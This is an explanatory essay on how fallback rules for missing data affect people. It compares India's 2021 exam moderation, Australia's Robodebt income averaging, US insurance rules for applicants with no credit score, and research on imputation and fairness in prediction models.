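Justice for All also wanted schools to publish, before the results became final, the documents explaining how they had assessed students, according to Careers360's *Plea in HC to direct CBSE schools to publish docs* (2021). Students could then have seen how their school had scaled its marks and objected in time. The policy required schools to seal these documents and keep them for possible inspection by the board.

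A later case about the Class 12 moderation rules, *Aditya Gaba And Ors vs Union Of India & Ors* (Singh, 2022), ended without a ruling on whether the rules were fair. After recording that the students' lawyer no longer pressed that question, the judge told the school to decide their complaint, preferably within three months.

### Who was affected, and the later exam

On 30 July 2021 the board published most Class 12 results but held back those of 65,184 students. Business Standard's *CBSE Class 12* (2021) reports that about 1,060 new schools were still waiting for results because they had no reference year. If all the delayed students attended these schools, the schools would have averaged about 61 students each and accounted for 4.5% of registered candidates. The true share may be lower, because the board could have delayed some results for other reasons.

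This count is much more reliable than the 94 schools usually cited for the IB, because it covers schools the board itself had identified as lacking a reference. But it is a national total, and neither the policy nor the court orders show how many new schools were in poor districts, which average each school used, or how results differed by region or type of school. The worked example shows how a strong school in a poor district could lose marks, but we don't know how often this happened.

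Students dissatisfied with their Class 12 marks could escape the cap only by sitting an exam between 15 August and 15 September, which would measure their own performance regardless of any school's record. Under the policy, the exam mark was final, even if it was lower. My Kolkata Edugraph (2021) reports that 34,317 students took exams to improve their scores, about 2.4% of those registered. By November, some of them were asking the Supreme Court to let them keep their original marks instead of being declared failed, and the court agreed to examine their case.

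Many students may have skipped the exam because they were unwilling to take the risk, so low take-up does not show that they thought their marks were fair. The exam did produce some of the evidence missing for the IB's 2020 grades, because the board has both a calculated mark and an exam mark for each student who sat it. It could compare the average difference between the two marks at new schools with that at established ones, separately for poor and rich districts. Students who expected to gain were more likely to enter, so the differences would overstate the errors for students as a whole. But this was true at both kinds of school, so a much larger difference at new schools in poor districts would still be good evidence that the fallback had harmed them.

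## Australia's Robodebt scheme: annual income spread evenly over the year

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government filled gaps in welfare recipients' fortnightly income records with averages of their own annual income, taken from tax records, whereas the exam boards used other schools' results. This could produce a false debt even when the annual figure was correct, because Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme became known as Robodebt because software did much of the checking that officials had done before.

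The software estimated past earnings rather than forecasting future ones. Payslips or an employer's payroll could usually establish what a person had actually earned in a given fortnight.

### Annual totals and fortnightly benefits

People on benefits reported their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them. The tax office held income totals, typically for a whole financial year, from July to June. Centrelink therefore had no fortnightly tax office figures to check the reports against.

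According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a first class-action settlement (Murphy, 2021), the system divided the tax office's total for a person's income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person got a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If they sent no information, or not enough, the system treated their reports as wrong, replaced them with the average and calculated a debt.

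Centrelink already had the fortnightly figures people had reported at the time, but the system discarded them because they differed from the average. If someone's income varied during the year, even honest reports were bound to differ from it.

### A worked example

In a simplified, invented example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on a benefit with no other income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

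| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True income | A$2,000 | nil |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Signed error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 |
| Overpayment found, per fortnight | none (no benefit paid) | A$425 |

The A$425 is half of the A$850 by which the averaged income exceeds A$150. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would produce no error for someone who earned and reported A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year.

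Averaging understates this person's income while they were working and overstates it while they were claiming benefits. These errors cancel over the year, but only the overstatement affects the benefit calculation, because the person wasn't claiming while they worked. It therefore produces a false overpayment with no underpayment to offset it.

Averaging can also understate a debt. A person who is on benefit all year, earns A$600 every second fortnight and reports none of it owes 13 × 0.5 × (600 − 150) = A$2,925. Averaging gives an income of A$300 a fortnight and a debt of 26 × 0.5 × (300 − 150) = A$1,950, because it applies the A$150 exemption in 26 fortnights instead of 13.

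The result depends heavily on the period over which the system spreads the total. Murphy refers to equal amounts over the "relevant period of employment". If the tax record had shown that the half-year worker's job lasted 13 fortnights, the same rule would have assigned A$2,000 to each of those fortnights and nothing to the rest, and there would have been no debt. But correct dates would not have helped a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and worked different hours each week.

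### How many people, and who was most exposed

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. According to Murphy, it recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These totals measure debts raised without a lawful basis, not the size of the errors caused by averaging. Some people really had been overpaid, and the government argued for a while that it could therefore keep their money.

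Murphy wrote that the risk should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers, since many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that in 2018 about a quarter of all Australian employees had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, as did 51% of casual workers. Seasonal workers and students had the further problem that their income and benefit periods could cut across the tax year, as happens for a student whose academic year runs from March to November.

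The reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019, nearly 687,000 of them, fell heavily on the young and the unemployed.

| | Share of reviews ending in a debt | Share of all payment recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Aged under 35 | nearly 60% | just under 39% |
| Youth Allowance (young students and jobseekers) | 28% | 12.7% |
| Newstart (the main unemployment benefit) | 47% | 30.5% |

This is what we would expect if averaging harmed people with irregular work, but it doesn't prove it, because the figures mix false debts with real ones and people who move in and out of work also have more chances to misreport their income. Measuring the disparate impact would require comparing averaged debts with correct ones, separately for people with steady and varying pay.

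The policy also conflicted with the rest of the benefit system. Whiteford points out that governments since the 1980s had designed the income test to encourage part-time work. A person whose earnings reduced their benefit to zero could stay in the system for up to six fortnights without reapplying, so that they would not be afraid to accept irregular shifts. People who worked in the way these rules encouraged had uneven incomes, which averaging got wrong.

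### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, officials checked each discrepancy and collected records from employers before deciding whether a person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the person had to show that they owed nothing. This reversed both the earlier practice and the legal burden of proof, because the Social Security Act requires the government to prove that a debt exists.

Some reviews went back to 2010, so people had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department could have compelled employers and banks to produce these records. Leaving that work to recipients allowed the scheme to expand greatly. Whiteford cites a Senate committee's finding that "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in 2016–17.

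Failing to respond also counted against people. Just over half of the reviews that found a debt concerned people who no longer received any payment, and some of them had not kept their addresses up to date. The system treated people who had never seen the letter the same as people who had read it and had no answer. Others simply paid, partly because they couldn't get their old wage records.

The best-documented example is Amato, a former student whose case tested the scheme's legality. She learned of a debt of just over A$3,200, plus a 10% penalty for "not engaging", when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. After she went to court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, Centrelink asked her employers for the missing information, which it could have done from the start, and recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

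The loss rule applies here with its sign reversed. Suppose that 60% of casual workers under review can't produce payslips, and that averaging overstates those workers' debts by a mean of A$2,000. The average loss across all casual workers under review is then 0.6 × A$2,000 = A$1,200. Workers with steady pay lose nothing, even if none of them can produce payslips. Missing payslips and large averaging errors probably went together in practice, since a person who has had five short jobs has more payslips to find than a person who has had one long one.

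### The government's case for averaging

The government presented Robodebt as a way to recover overpayments caused by people declaring their income incorrectly. It was the main part of a 2015 budget package on welfare "integrity" that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a second settlement, cites the commission's finding that the idea took shape while the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was promising to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

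Recovering real overpayments is a legitimate aim, and comparing benefit records with tax records, as Australia had done since 1991, is a sensible way to find cases worth checking. Robodebt's mistake was to treat a gap between the records as proof of an overpayment rather than a reason to ask questions.

Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence that the result was reliable, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Yet one of officials' three arguments for averaging was that it had always been used. Officials also argued that the new process would spare employers and other third parties paperwork, which it did by shifting the work to recipients.

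Averaging came last in the sequence, after the letter and the deadline, and in public they most often argued that it was a "last resort". But Whiteford reports that nearly 70% of the debts involved full or partial averaging, so the fallback rule was the normal method. A rule gets less scrutiny than the main calculation when its designers expect to use it rarely, and here nobody seems to have asked how often people would fail to reply.

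The department had a warning in 2014, when it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, which amounts to a masking test. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual figure. The summary doesn't give the size or direction of the differences, and some may have been trivial. Since the department already had the manual figures, the obvious next step was to measure the signed errors and see whose debts were too high. Yet in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found that the department had not modelled how much it might over-recover.

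### Why averaging was unlawful

Under the Social Security Act, a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, and they owed a debt only if they had received more than that entitlement. An annual total doesn't show when a person earned the money, so on its own it can't establish that they were overpaid in a particular fortnight.

The court's 2021 declaration covers only debts that assumed a person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported, with averaged tax data as the sole basis for that assumption. A debt could still be valid if there was other evidence, for example that the person was likely to have earned a constant wage. The law therefore allowed averaging where the government had grounds to believe that the person's income was constant, which is the one condition that makes averaging accurate.

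In late 2014 a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Morrison signed a briefing which mentioned that the law would have to change. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated, falsely according to the Royal Commission, that there would be no change to how income was assessed.

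The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, rejected averaging in about 29 cases up to May 2017. The government did not change the scheme, nor did it appeal to a court, which could have settled the question. In 2019 it avoided a ruling in another former student's case by dropping the debt. That November it conceded that Amato's debt was invalid, and it later consented to the declaration in the class action. Because of these concessions, no judge decided the question after a contested trial, but the Royal Commission reached the same conclusion. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records the Commission's finding that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Act's rules for calculating income.

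### Repayment and compensation

In 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had recovered on averaged debts and cancelled the unpaid ones. The class action settled for a further A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. Some of those affected told the court they had suffered hardship and severe anxiety, and one mother said her son had taken his own life after a demand for money she says he did not owe.

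The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. Some supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the approval of the 2021 settlement and approved a larger one, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, less a litigation funder's commission and some smaller payments.

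People who repaid money on an averaged debt can generally receive a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. People who never repaid anything can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, and so can people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. One objector complained that victims again had to provide evidence they had been in no position to keep, but Beach considered the requirements proportionate.

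AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people would share the money, which the government planned to exempt from tax and benefit income tests. It also reported that payments would arrive before the end of the year. The court's timetable is slower, with fixed payments complete by February 2027 and individual claims by the end of July 2028.

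SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government had never collected. The money paid back or newly promised comes to about A$1.4 billion, before the cost of administering the refunds. By either measure, the scheme lost money, although it was meant to save A$1.7 billion.

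### Accountability

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

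The NACC cleared the other four. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the NACC's conclusion that he had not acted corruptly and said it also cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

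Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would apply to any automated fallback rule. The first is that agencies that automate decisions should publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The second is that the government should consider giving a body the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. If the averaging rule had been published, outsiders could have tested it on a case like the half-year worker's before the first letters went out. As late as 2019, when the Senate asked how many people had had their income averaged, the department replied that the number "was not readily available".

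## Insurance in the United States: a legal rule for people with no credit history

Robodebt's averaging had no basis in the law it was supposed to apply. In the United States, state legislatures have decided in advance what car and home insurers may do when an applicant has no credit history. Many of their laws copy a model law that permits three fallbacks but lets the insurer define the most important term, "neutral".

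### Why some applicants have no score

A *credit-based insurance score* summarises a person's borrowing record to predict their insurance claims. It draws on late payments, bankruptcies, the age of the person's accounts and how close they are to their credit limits. All major car insurers were using these scores by 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a report to Congress. The FTC analysed five insurers' policies from 2000 and 2001 and found that people with lower scores cost more in claims, even after it controlled for other risk factors, but it could not establish why.

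Some applicants are a "no hit", meaning the insurer can't find a credit file for them. Others have a "thin file", which has too little information to calculate a score.

The best-known estimates of how many people this affects come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015), in *Data Point*, subtracted the number of people with credit records from the adult population and concluded that 11% of adults had no record in 2010. The bureau corrected this estimate ten years later in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), which explains that the original data lacked records that contained only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts.

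| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Total without a score | 19.3% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

The correction halved the number of people with no record but hardly changed the total without a score. For insurance the total matters more, because the model law covers both groups. (The CFPB used a lending score, so the share without an insurance score may differ somewhat.)

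The 2025 correction did not cover the estimates by age, income and race, but the combined shares are probably still a fair guide to 2010, unless the missing records were concentrated in particular groups. More than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no score, compared with less than 40% of people aged 20 to 24. Almost half of adults in low-income neighbourhoods had no score, compared with fewer than 10% in upper-income ones. The share was about 28% for Black adults, 27% for Hispanic adults and 16% for white adults. The bureau inferred race from neighbourhoods and assumed that everyone of the same age in a neighbourhood was equally likely to lack a score, so the real racial gaps are probably wider.

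Fox Business' *1 in 10 Americans Don't Have a Credit Score or Credit Report* points out that recent immigrants may not have had time to build a credit record. The FTC could not measure this because it needed details from people's credit reports to look up where they were born, so it had no birthplace for most of the people without a score.

The racial gaps were smaller among insurance customers. The FTC estimated that 11.8% of African American customers had no score, compared with 11.6% of Hispanic, 9.6% of non-Hispanic white and 8.2% of Asian customers. One likely reason is that all these customers already had car insurance, and many people without a credit record may not own a car.

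### The three permitted fallbacks

The model law is the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), which the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) first adopted in 2002 and readopted on 15 November 2025. The states regulate insurance, so the act has no force in a state until that state adopts it. According to the FTC, 27 states had copied it or passed something very similar by June 2006.

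Under the act, an insurer may not consider missing credit information, or its inability to calculate a score, unless it does one of three things:

- It treats the applicant in some other way that the state's insurance regulator has approved, after presenting information that the missing history "relates to the risk for the insurer".
- It treats the applicant as having neutral credit information, "as defined by the insurer".
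- It leaves credit out and uses only its other criteria.

Illinois, Texas and Oregon keep the second and third options almost word for word, but their versions of the first differ a lot. North Dakota kept the requirement for approval. It enacted the model in 2003, according to Insurance Journal's *N.D. Enacts NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model; Kan. Bill Sent To Governor* (2003).

| State | What an insurer needs in order to use another treatment |
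|---|---|
| North Dakota | The insurance commissioner's approval |
| Illinois | A filing with the regulator, and an officer's certificate that the treatment is actuarially justified |
| Oregon | Actuarial data, submitted to the regulator, showing the separate risks of people with no file and people with no score |
| Texas | Statistical, actuarial or "reasonable underwriting information" that missing credit could make a difference to losses |

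The Illinois wording is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Use of credit information*, and Oregon's is in the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Absence of or Inability to Determine Credit History*. The Texas test, in the Texas Insurance Code's *Credit Scoring and Credit Information*, looks the weakest, because an insurer can meet it without claims data and the provision does not mention approval. A bill in the Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 981*, would have deleted all three exceptions, requiring insurers to price these applicants on everything except credit, which is the third option. The code still contains all three exceptions.

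Some states go further than the model law. According to *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state laws by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban the use of credit in car insurance pricing, so car insurers there need no fallback for missing credit history. Maryland bans the use of credit in home insurance. Its car insurers may use credit to price a new policy, but may not consider missing credit history. The chart's short summaries can mislead. For example, its main entry for Oregon suggests that insurers may never consider missing history, but Oregon's rules allow it.

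People build up credit records over time, so a fallback price should not be permanent. The model act requires insurers to update credit information at least every 36 months, and once a year if the customer asks. Texas added similar requirements in September 2025. But the act exempts insurers using a treatment approved by the regulator, so a recent immigrant who pays more under the first option could keep paying more after establishing good credit.

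Laws meant to protect people can also create new gaps. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred credit agencies from including medical debt in their reports. This helps people with unpaid hospital bills, but anyone whose file contained only medical debt now has no usable history, so their premium depends on the fallback rule.

### What "neutral" can mean

The model act does not define "neutral credit information", and an insurer could reasonably define it as the average score or as the score that leads to the average premium. These definitions give different prices, and leaving credit out gives a third price.

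In an invented example, a 22-year-old with no credit history applies for car insurance. The insurer charges people with her age, car and address $900 if their credit is good (typically a score of 800), $1,100 if it is middling (700) and $2,000 if it is poor (500). Among all the insurer's customers with credit scores, 50% have good credit, 30% middling and 20% poor.

The **average score** is 0.5 × 800 + 0.3 × 700 + 0.2 × 500 = 710. This falls in the middle band, so she pays $1,100.

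**Average premium.** The insurer averages the three prices instead: 0.5 × $900 + 0.3 × $1,100 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $1,180. This is higher because poor credit raises the price much more than good credit lowers it.

If the insurer leaves credit out, it fits a new formula that can't separate a customer with no credit history from other young, new customers, so she pays the average for that group. If 30% of them have good credit, 30% middling and 40% poor, she pays 0.3 × $900 + 0.3 × $1,100 + 0.4 × $2,000 = $1,400.

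Suppose that applicants like her with no credit history really cost enough in claims to justify a premium of $1,250.

| Fallback | Premium | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | $1,100 | −$150 |
| Average premium | $1,180 | −$70 |
| Credit left out | $1,400 | +$150 |

A positive error means that she pays too much. Leaving credit out is the most expensive option for her, even though it sounds like the fairest, because her age and short time with the insurer then stand in for other people's poor credit. Similarly, in the FTC's data, being a new customer predicted considerably higher claims in a model without credit scores than in one with them. For someone whose peers mostly have good credit, leaving credit out could be the cheapest option. If the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%, the same three prices would average $1,050.

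An insurer could also leave credit out by skipping that step of the calculation. The price then depends on where the calculation starts. She pays $900 if it starts from the price for good credit and adds surcharges, but $2,000 if it starts from the price for poor credit and gives discounts.

The level of a neutral value matters much less when it applies to everyone. Washington's regulator temporarily banned credit from car and home insurance pricing, and the Washington Administrative Code let insurers replace their score factors with a "neutral rating factor". If all customers get the same factor, an insurer can offset a high or low value by changing its base price. But when only the people without scores get it, the neutral value determines how much they pay compared with everyone else. (The ban did not last. A court invalidated it in August 2022, as PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents'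 group, reported.)

### How risky people without scores are

The FTC compared two models that predict insurance claims. The first left out credit scores, and the second included them, with separate categories for people with no credit file and people with a thin one. The second model predicted claims 6% higher than the first for people with no file, and 2% higher for people with a thin file. People with no file therefore seem to have cost insurers slightly more than their other characteristics suggested.

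The FTC considered this unlikely to be an important source of racial differences in premiums, and the loss rule supports that. If every group had the same extra risk, charging for it would raise the average premium by 0.097 × 6% + 0.021 × 2% = 0.62% for African American customers and by 0.50% for white customers, a difference of about $1.20 on a $1,000 premium. Using scores at all had a much larger effect, raising average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans who had a score.

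This evidence is useful but old, and people without records today may be quite different. It also averages over teenagers, retired people and immigrants, whose risks could differ widely. And the FTC measured predicted claims, not prices, so insurers could have charged people without scores much more than 6% extra.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn what insurers charge, because the model act treats any filing about credit information as a trade secret. Texas instead makes insurers' scoring models public as soon as the regulator receives them.

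### Whether missing history should count

Insurers defend using credit scores by arguing that premiums should match risk. If people with no credit file make more claims, the same argument supports charging them more, and putting them in a separate category is more accurate than treating their credit as average. The FTC added that an insurer that can't charge for a known risk has a reason to avoid the customers who carry it. It doubted that this would be a serious problem with credit scores, because insurers don't see a person's score until that person applies.

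A neutral default could also reward people with poor credit for hiding their records, though in practice they seldom can. Many states let people freeze their credit reports, but the NAIC chart lists numerous freeze laws that exempt insurers.

The argument against this is that a missing record often reflects which financial services a person could get, not how they drive. Brevoort and colleagues note that payday lenders and lenders who take cars as security generally don't report to the credit agencies, so a person who repaid several such loans on time may have no record, whereas repaying a credit card would have given them a good one. A person with a mistake in their file can dispute it and get a new premium, but a person with no file may have to borrow money to create one. The model act forbids insurers to penalise someone *solely* for not having a credit card account, which is a much narrower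 protection.

The act also bars scores calculated from income, address, ethnic group or nationality. A surcharge for having no score would fall mostly on young people and people in poor neighbourhoods, and probably on recent immigrants, even though it would use none of these factors.

Claims data can settle part of this disagreement. If people without a credit file cost more to insure only because many of them are young, the extra risk should disappear once the insurer accounts for age, and charging for both age and missing credit would count the same risk twice. Washington requires insurers to support any price difference for missing credit with actuarial data "based on demographic factors", according to the Washington Administrative Code's *Should an insurer submit actuarial data based on demographic factors*. That data could reveal such double counting. Checking whether missing history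 stands in for race is harder. The FTC tested this for credit scores and found only a small effect, but it had no individual data on race for most people without scores.

Even if the extra risk is real, a legislature can decide that other customers should pay for it. On the FTC's figures, they would pay little more. If 8% of customers have no credit file and each costs the insurer $60 more than a $1,000 premium covers, making up the difference would add about $5 to each of the other customers' premiums.

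## Experiments that compare ways of filling in missing data

In the insurance example, the same driver paid a different premium under each fallback rule. The figures were invented because insurers and exam boards rarely publish the results that other rules would have produced. Researchers can compare rules using medical and student records, by changing only how the gaps are filled and comparing the results for each group.

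### A simulation with three causes of missing tests

In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 101,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belonged to a minority group. Two-thirds of each group had a disease, which a model had to detect from two test results. The disease raised one test in the majority and the other in the minority, from an average of 0 to an average of 1. Only the test that responds to the disease in the majority had gaps, so minority patients averaged 0 on it whether or not they were ill. (The coordinates printed in the paper have the two tests the other way round, but the published errors fit only this arrangement.)

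The researchers deleted half the results on that test for some of the patients, and did so in three separate ways:

- To imitate limited access to care, they deleted results from minority patients regardless of their health.
- To imitate a guideline that suits only the majority, they deleted results from patients who scored high on the *other* test. In the minority, these were mostly the ill patients.
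- To imitate doctors who test only when they expect to learn something, they deleted results that were themselves high.

They then filled each gap with the average for all patients, the average for the patient's own group, or a value predicted from the other test by multiple imputation. One version of multiple imputation also used group membership, and another added a flag marking the result as missing.

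The *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the filled-in value and the true one. The researchers measured the accuracy of the final predictions with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows the results for minority patients, averaged over 100 runs.

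| Cause of the gaps | Error, population average | Error, group average | AUC, population average | AUC, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.493 | 0.062 | 0.679 | 0.872 |
| Guideline | 0.490 | 0.062 | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Doctors' expectations | 0.020 | 0.370 | 0.641 | 0.650 |

These differences barely show in the results for the whole population. Under limited access, the AUC for the minority ranged from 0.651 to 0.872 depending on the method, but the overall AUC was always 0.995 or 0.996 because the minority made up only one patient in a hundred.

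Under limited access, the group average was clearly better than the population average. The population average was about 0.66, which is typical of a population in which most people are ill. Filling it in for randomly chosen minority patients made some of them look ill for no reason.

When doctors' expectations caused the gaps, the group average was much less accurate than the population average. High results were rare in the minority, and the deleted ones averaged about 0.6. The minority's remaining results averaged about 0 and the population's about 0.5, so the group average was wrong by 0.6 and the population average by 0.1. Squared, these errors are 0.36 and 0.01, which account for nearly all of the published error for the group average and about half of the much smaller published error for the population average.

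The guideline results show that more accurate imputation isn't always fairer. Using the group average cut the minority's reconstruction error by almost seven-eighths but made the predictions for the minority worse, probably because most minority patients with gaps were ill. The population average wrongly gave them a high result, which raises the predicted risk in a model fitted mainly to the majority. The accurate value, near 0, made them look healthy. Nobody should rely on a wrong value happening to produce the right prediction, as it did here, but the result shows that checking the filled-in values can't replace checking the predictions.

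### Intensive-care patients

Jeanselme and colleagues repeated the comparison with MIMIC III, a widely used hospital database. They selected 36,296 adults who had survived their first 24 hours in intensive care, and used the latest results of 67 laboratory tests to predict who would die in the following seven days. Nobody knows what the missing results would have been, so they could evaluate the predictions but not the filled-in values.

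The gaps were probably not random. Patients who died had more test orders on the first day than those who survived (7.6 against 5.7 on average), but had results for fewer different tests (37 against 41). Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer orders than other patients, though it's unclear from the data whether this was because of their illnesses or their treatment.

To see what the predictions might mean in practice, the researchers supposed that a hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows the share of patients who died but would not have received priority care.

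| | Population average | Group average | Population average plus flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 27.1% | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Other patients | 36.6% | 35.0% | 29.9% |
| Women | 34.8% | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| Men | 36.7% | 39.4% | 29.6% |
| Public insurance | 33.6% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Private insurance | 43.7% | 59.6% | 30.2% |

The model missed fewer of the deaths among Black patients than among others when it used the population average, but more when it used separate averages for Black and other patients. The overall AUC barely changed (0.745 and 0.744), so a developer comparing overall performance would have had no reason to prefer either model.

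The result for Black patients is uncertain because the published standard deviations imply that only about 36 of them died in the test data, so the change from 27.1% to 45.8% amounts to about 7 people. The result for privately insured patients is more certain because it is based on roughly 145 deaths. Group averages harmed these patients a lot here and slightly helped publicly insured patients, which goes against the idea that group averages mainly harm disadvantaged patients.

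With group averages, the model ranked patients within each group about as well as before. The AUC went from 0.807 to 0.802 for Black patients and from 0.753 to 0.755 for privately insured patients. The group averages must therefore have lowered these groups' predicted risks relative to everyone else's, leaving more of their patients below the common cut-off. This may be because filling dozens of gaps with group-specific values lets the model identify a patient's group.

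### Predicting who finishes college

*Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) used models to predict whether American students who attended four-year colleges would get a bachelor's degree. The data came from the Education Longitudinal Study, a national survey that followed tenth-graders from 2002 to 2012. Many answers were missing, including a third of those about students' relationships with teachers and a quarter of those about student loans. *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success* (Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the paper.

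Both papers compare dropping the records of every student with missing data to filling in the data with an average, multiple imputation, or the average of the most similar students. Filling in the data made four kinds of model more accurate, but it also widened the difference between the share of Black and Hispanic students predicted to get a degree and the share of other students. The three imputation methods gave similar results. A fairness test that compares only the shares predicted to get a degree is called *statistical parity*.

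The papers present this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their published counts for one set of predictions suggest a different explanation.

| | Students with gaps deleted | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Black students in the test data | 19 | 114 |
| Black students predicted to get a degree | 79% | 68% |
| Other students predicted to get a degree | 83% | 82% |
| Black students who got a degree | 68% | 54% |
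| Other students who got a degree | 74% | 71% |

The predicted gap grew from 4 points to 14, but the real gap in the test data also grew, from 6 points to 17. Deletion had made the remaining students look more equal by removing many of the Black students who did not finish, without making the model fairer.

An audit of signed error would compare predictions with outcomes. The model was too optimistic about all students, and more so about Black students than about others, by about 1 point after deletion and 3 points after filling the gaps. The smaller test set had only 19 Black students, so that difference means very little. An optimistic prediction also doesn't necessarily help a student, because colleges use such models to decide who gets extra advice, and a student wrongly expected to succeed may not get any.

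Chance also had a large effect. When the researchers filled in the missing data but split the students into training and test sets slightly differently, the predicted gap for Black students was 24 points instead of 14. A real difference between imputation methods would have to be large to be distinguishable from this chance variation.

The conclusion also depends on the fairness measure. In the 2021 paper, filling in missing data made little difference to *equal opportunity*, which compares between groups how often the model correctly predicts success for students who get a degree. But it worsened *predictive equality*, which compares between groups how often the model wrongly predicts success for students who don't.

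Both papers try to imitate future students by randomly altering the test data, with conflicting results. After changing students' recorded race, Anahideh and colleagues found that models using filled-in data became fairer and more accurate, while Nezami and colleagues found that they became much less fair and accurate, and that deletion worked better. Neither result is strong evidence about real social change, because randomly reassigning race mixes the groups together, which would tend to shrink any racial gap.

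### Judging fairness on complete records only

Deleting incomplete records affects the measurement of fairness as well as the model. In *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, Zhang and Long point out that people with complete records may differ substantially from the whole population, depending on why data are missing. A model that treats groups equally among people with complete records may therefore treat them unequally when used on everyone.

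Deleting records with missing values left 1,235 of the 5,521 students in the college data, or 22%. It left 24% of white students but only 17% of Black students, a difference too large to be chance. Yet Nezami and colleagues assume, based on statistical tests, that the data are missing completely at random, while acknowledging that nobody can prove this.

An earlier study, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), by Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, came to the opposite conclusion about deletion. According to Jeanselme and colleagues, it found that filling gaps with the average was fairer than dropping incomplete records. A literature review in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) suggests a reason for caution. It discusses a 2021 study by Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues that used six standard datasets and measured only statistical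 parity. If the incomplete rows contained more people with poor outcomes from both groups, the gap between the groups would be smaller in those rows, but not because anyone had treated them more fairly.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Deleting incomplete records makes a dataset look fairer if the people whose records were deleted were the most unequal, and less fair if they were the most alike.

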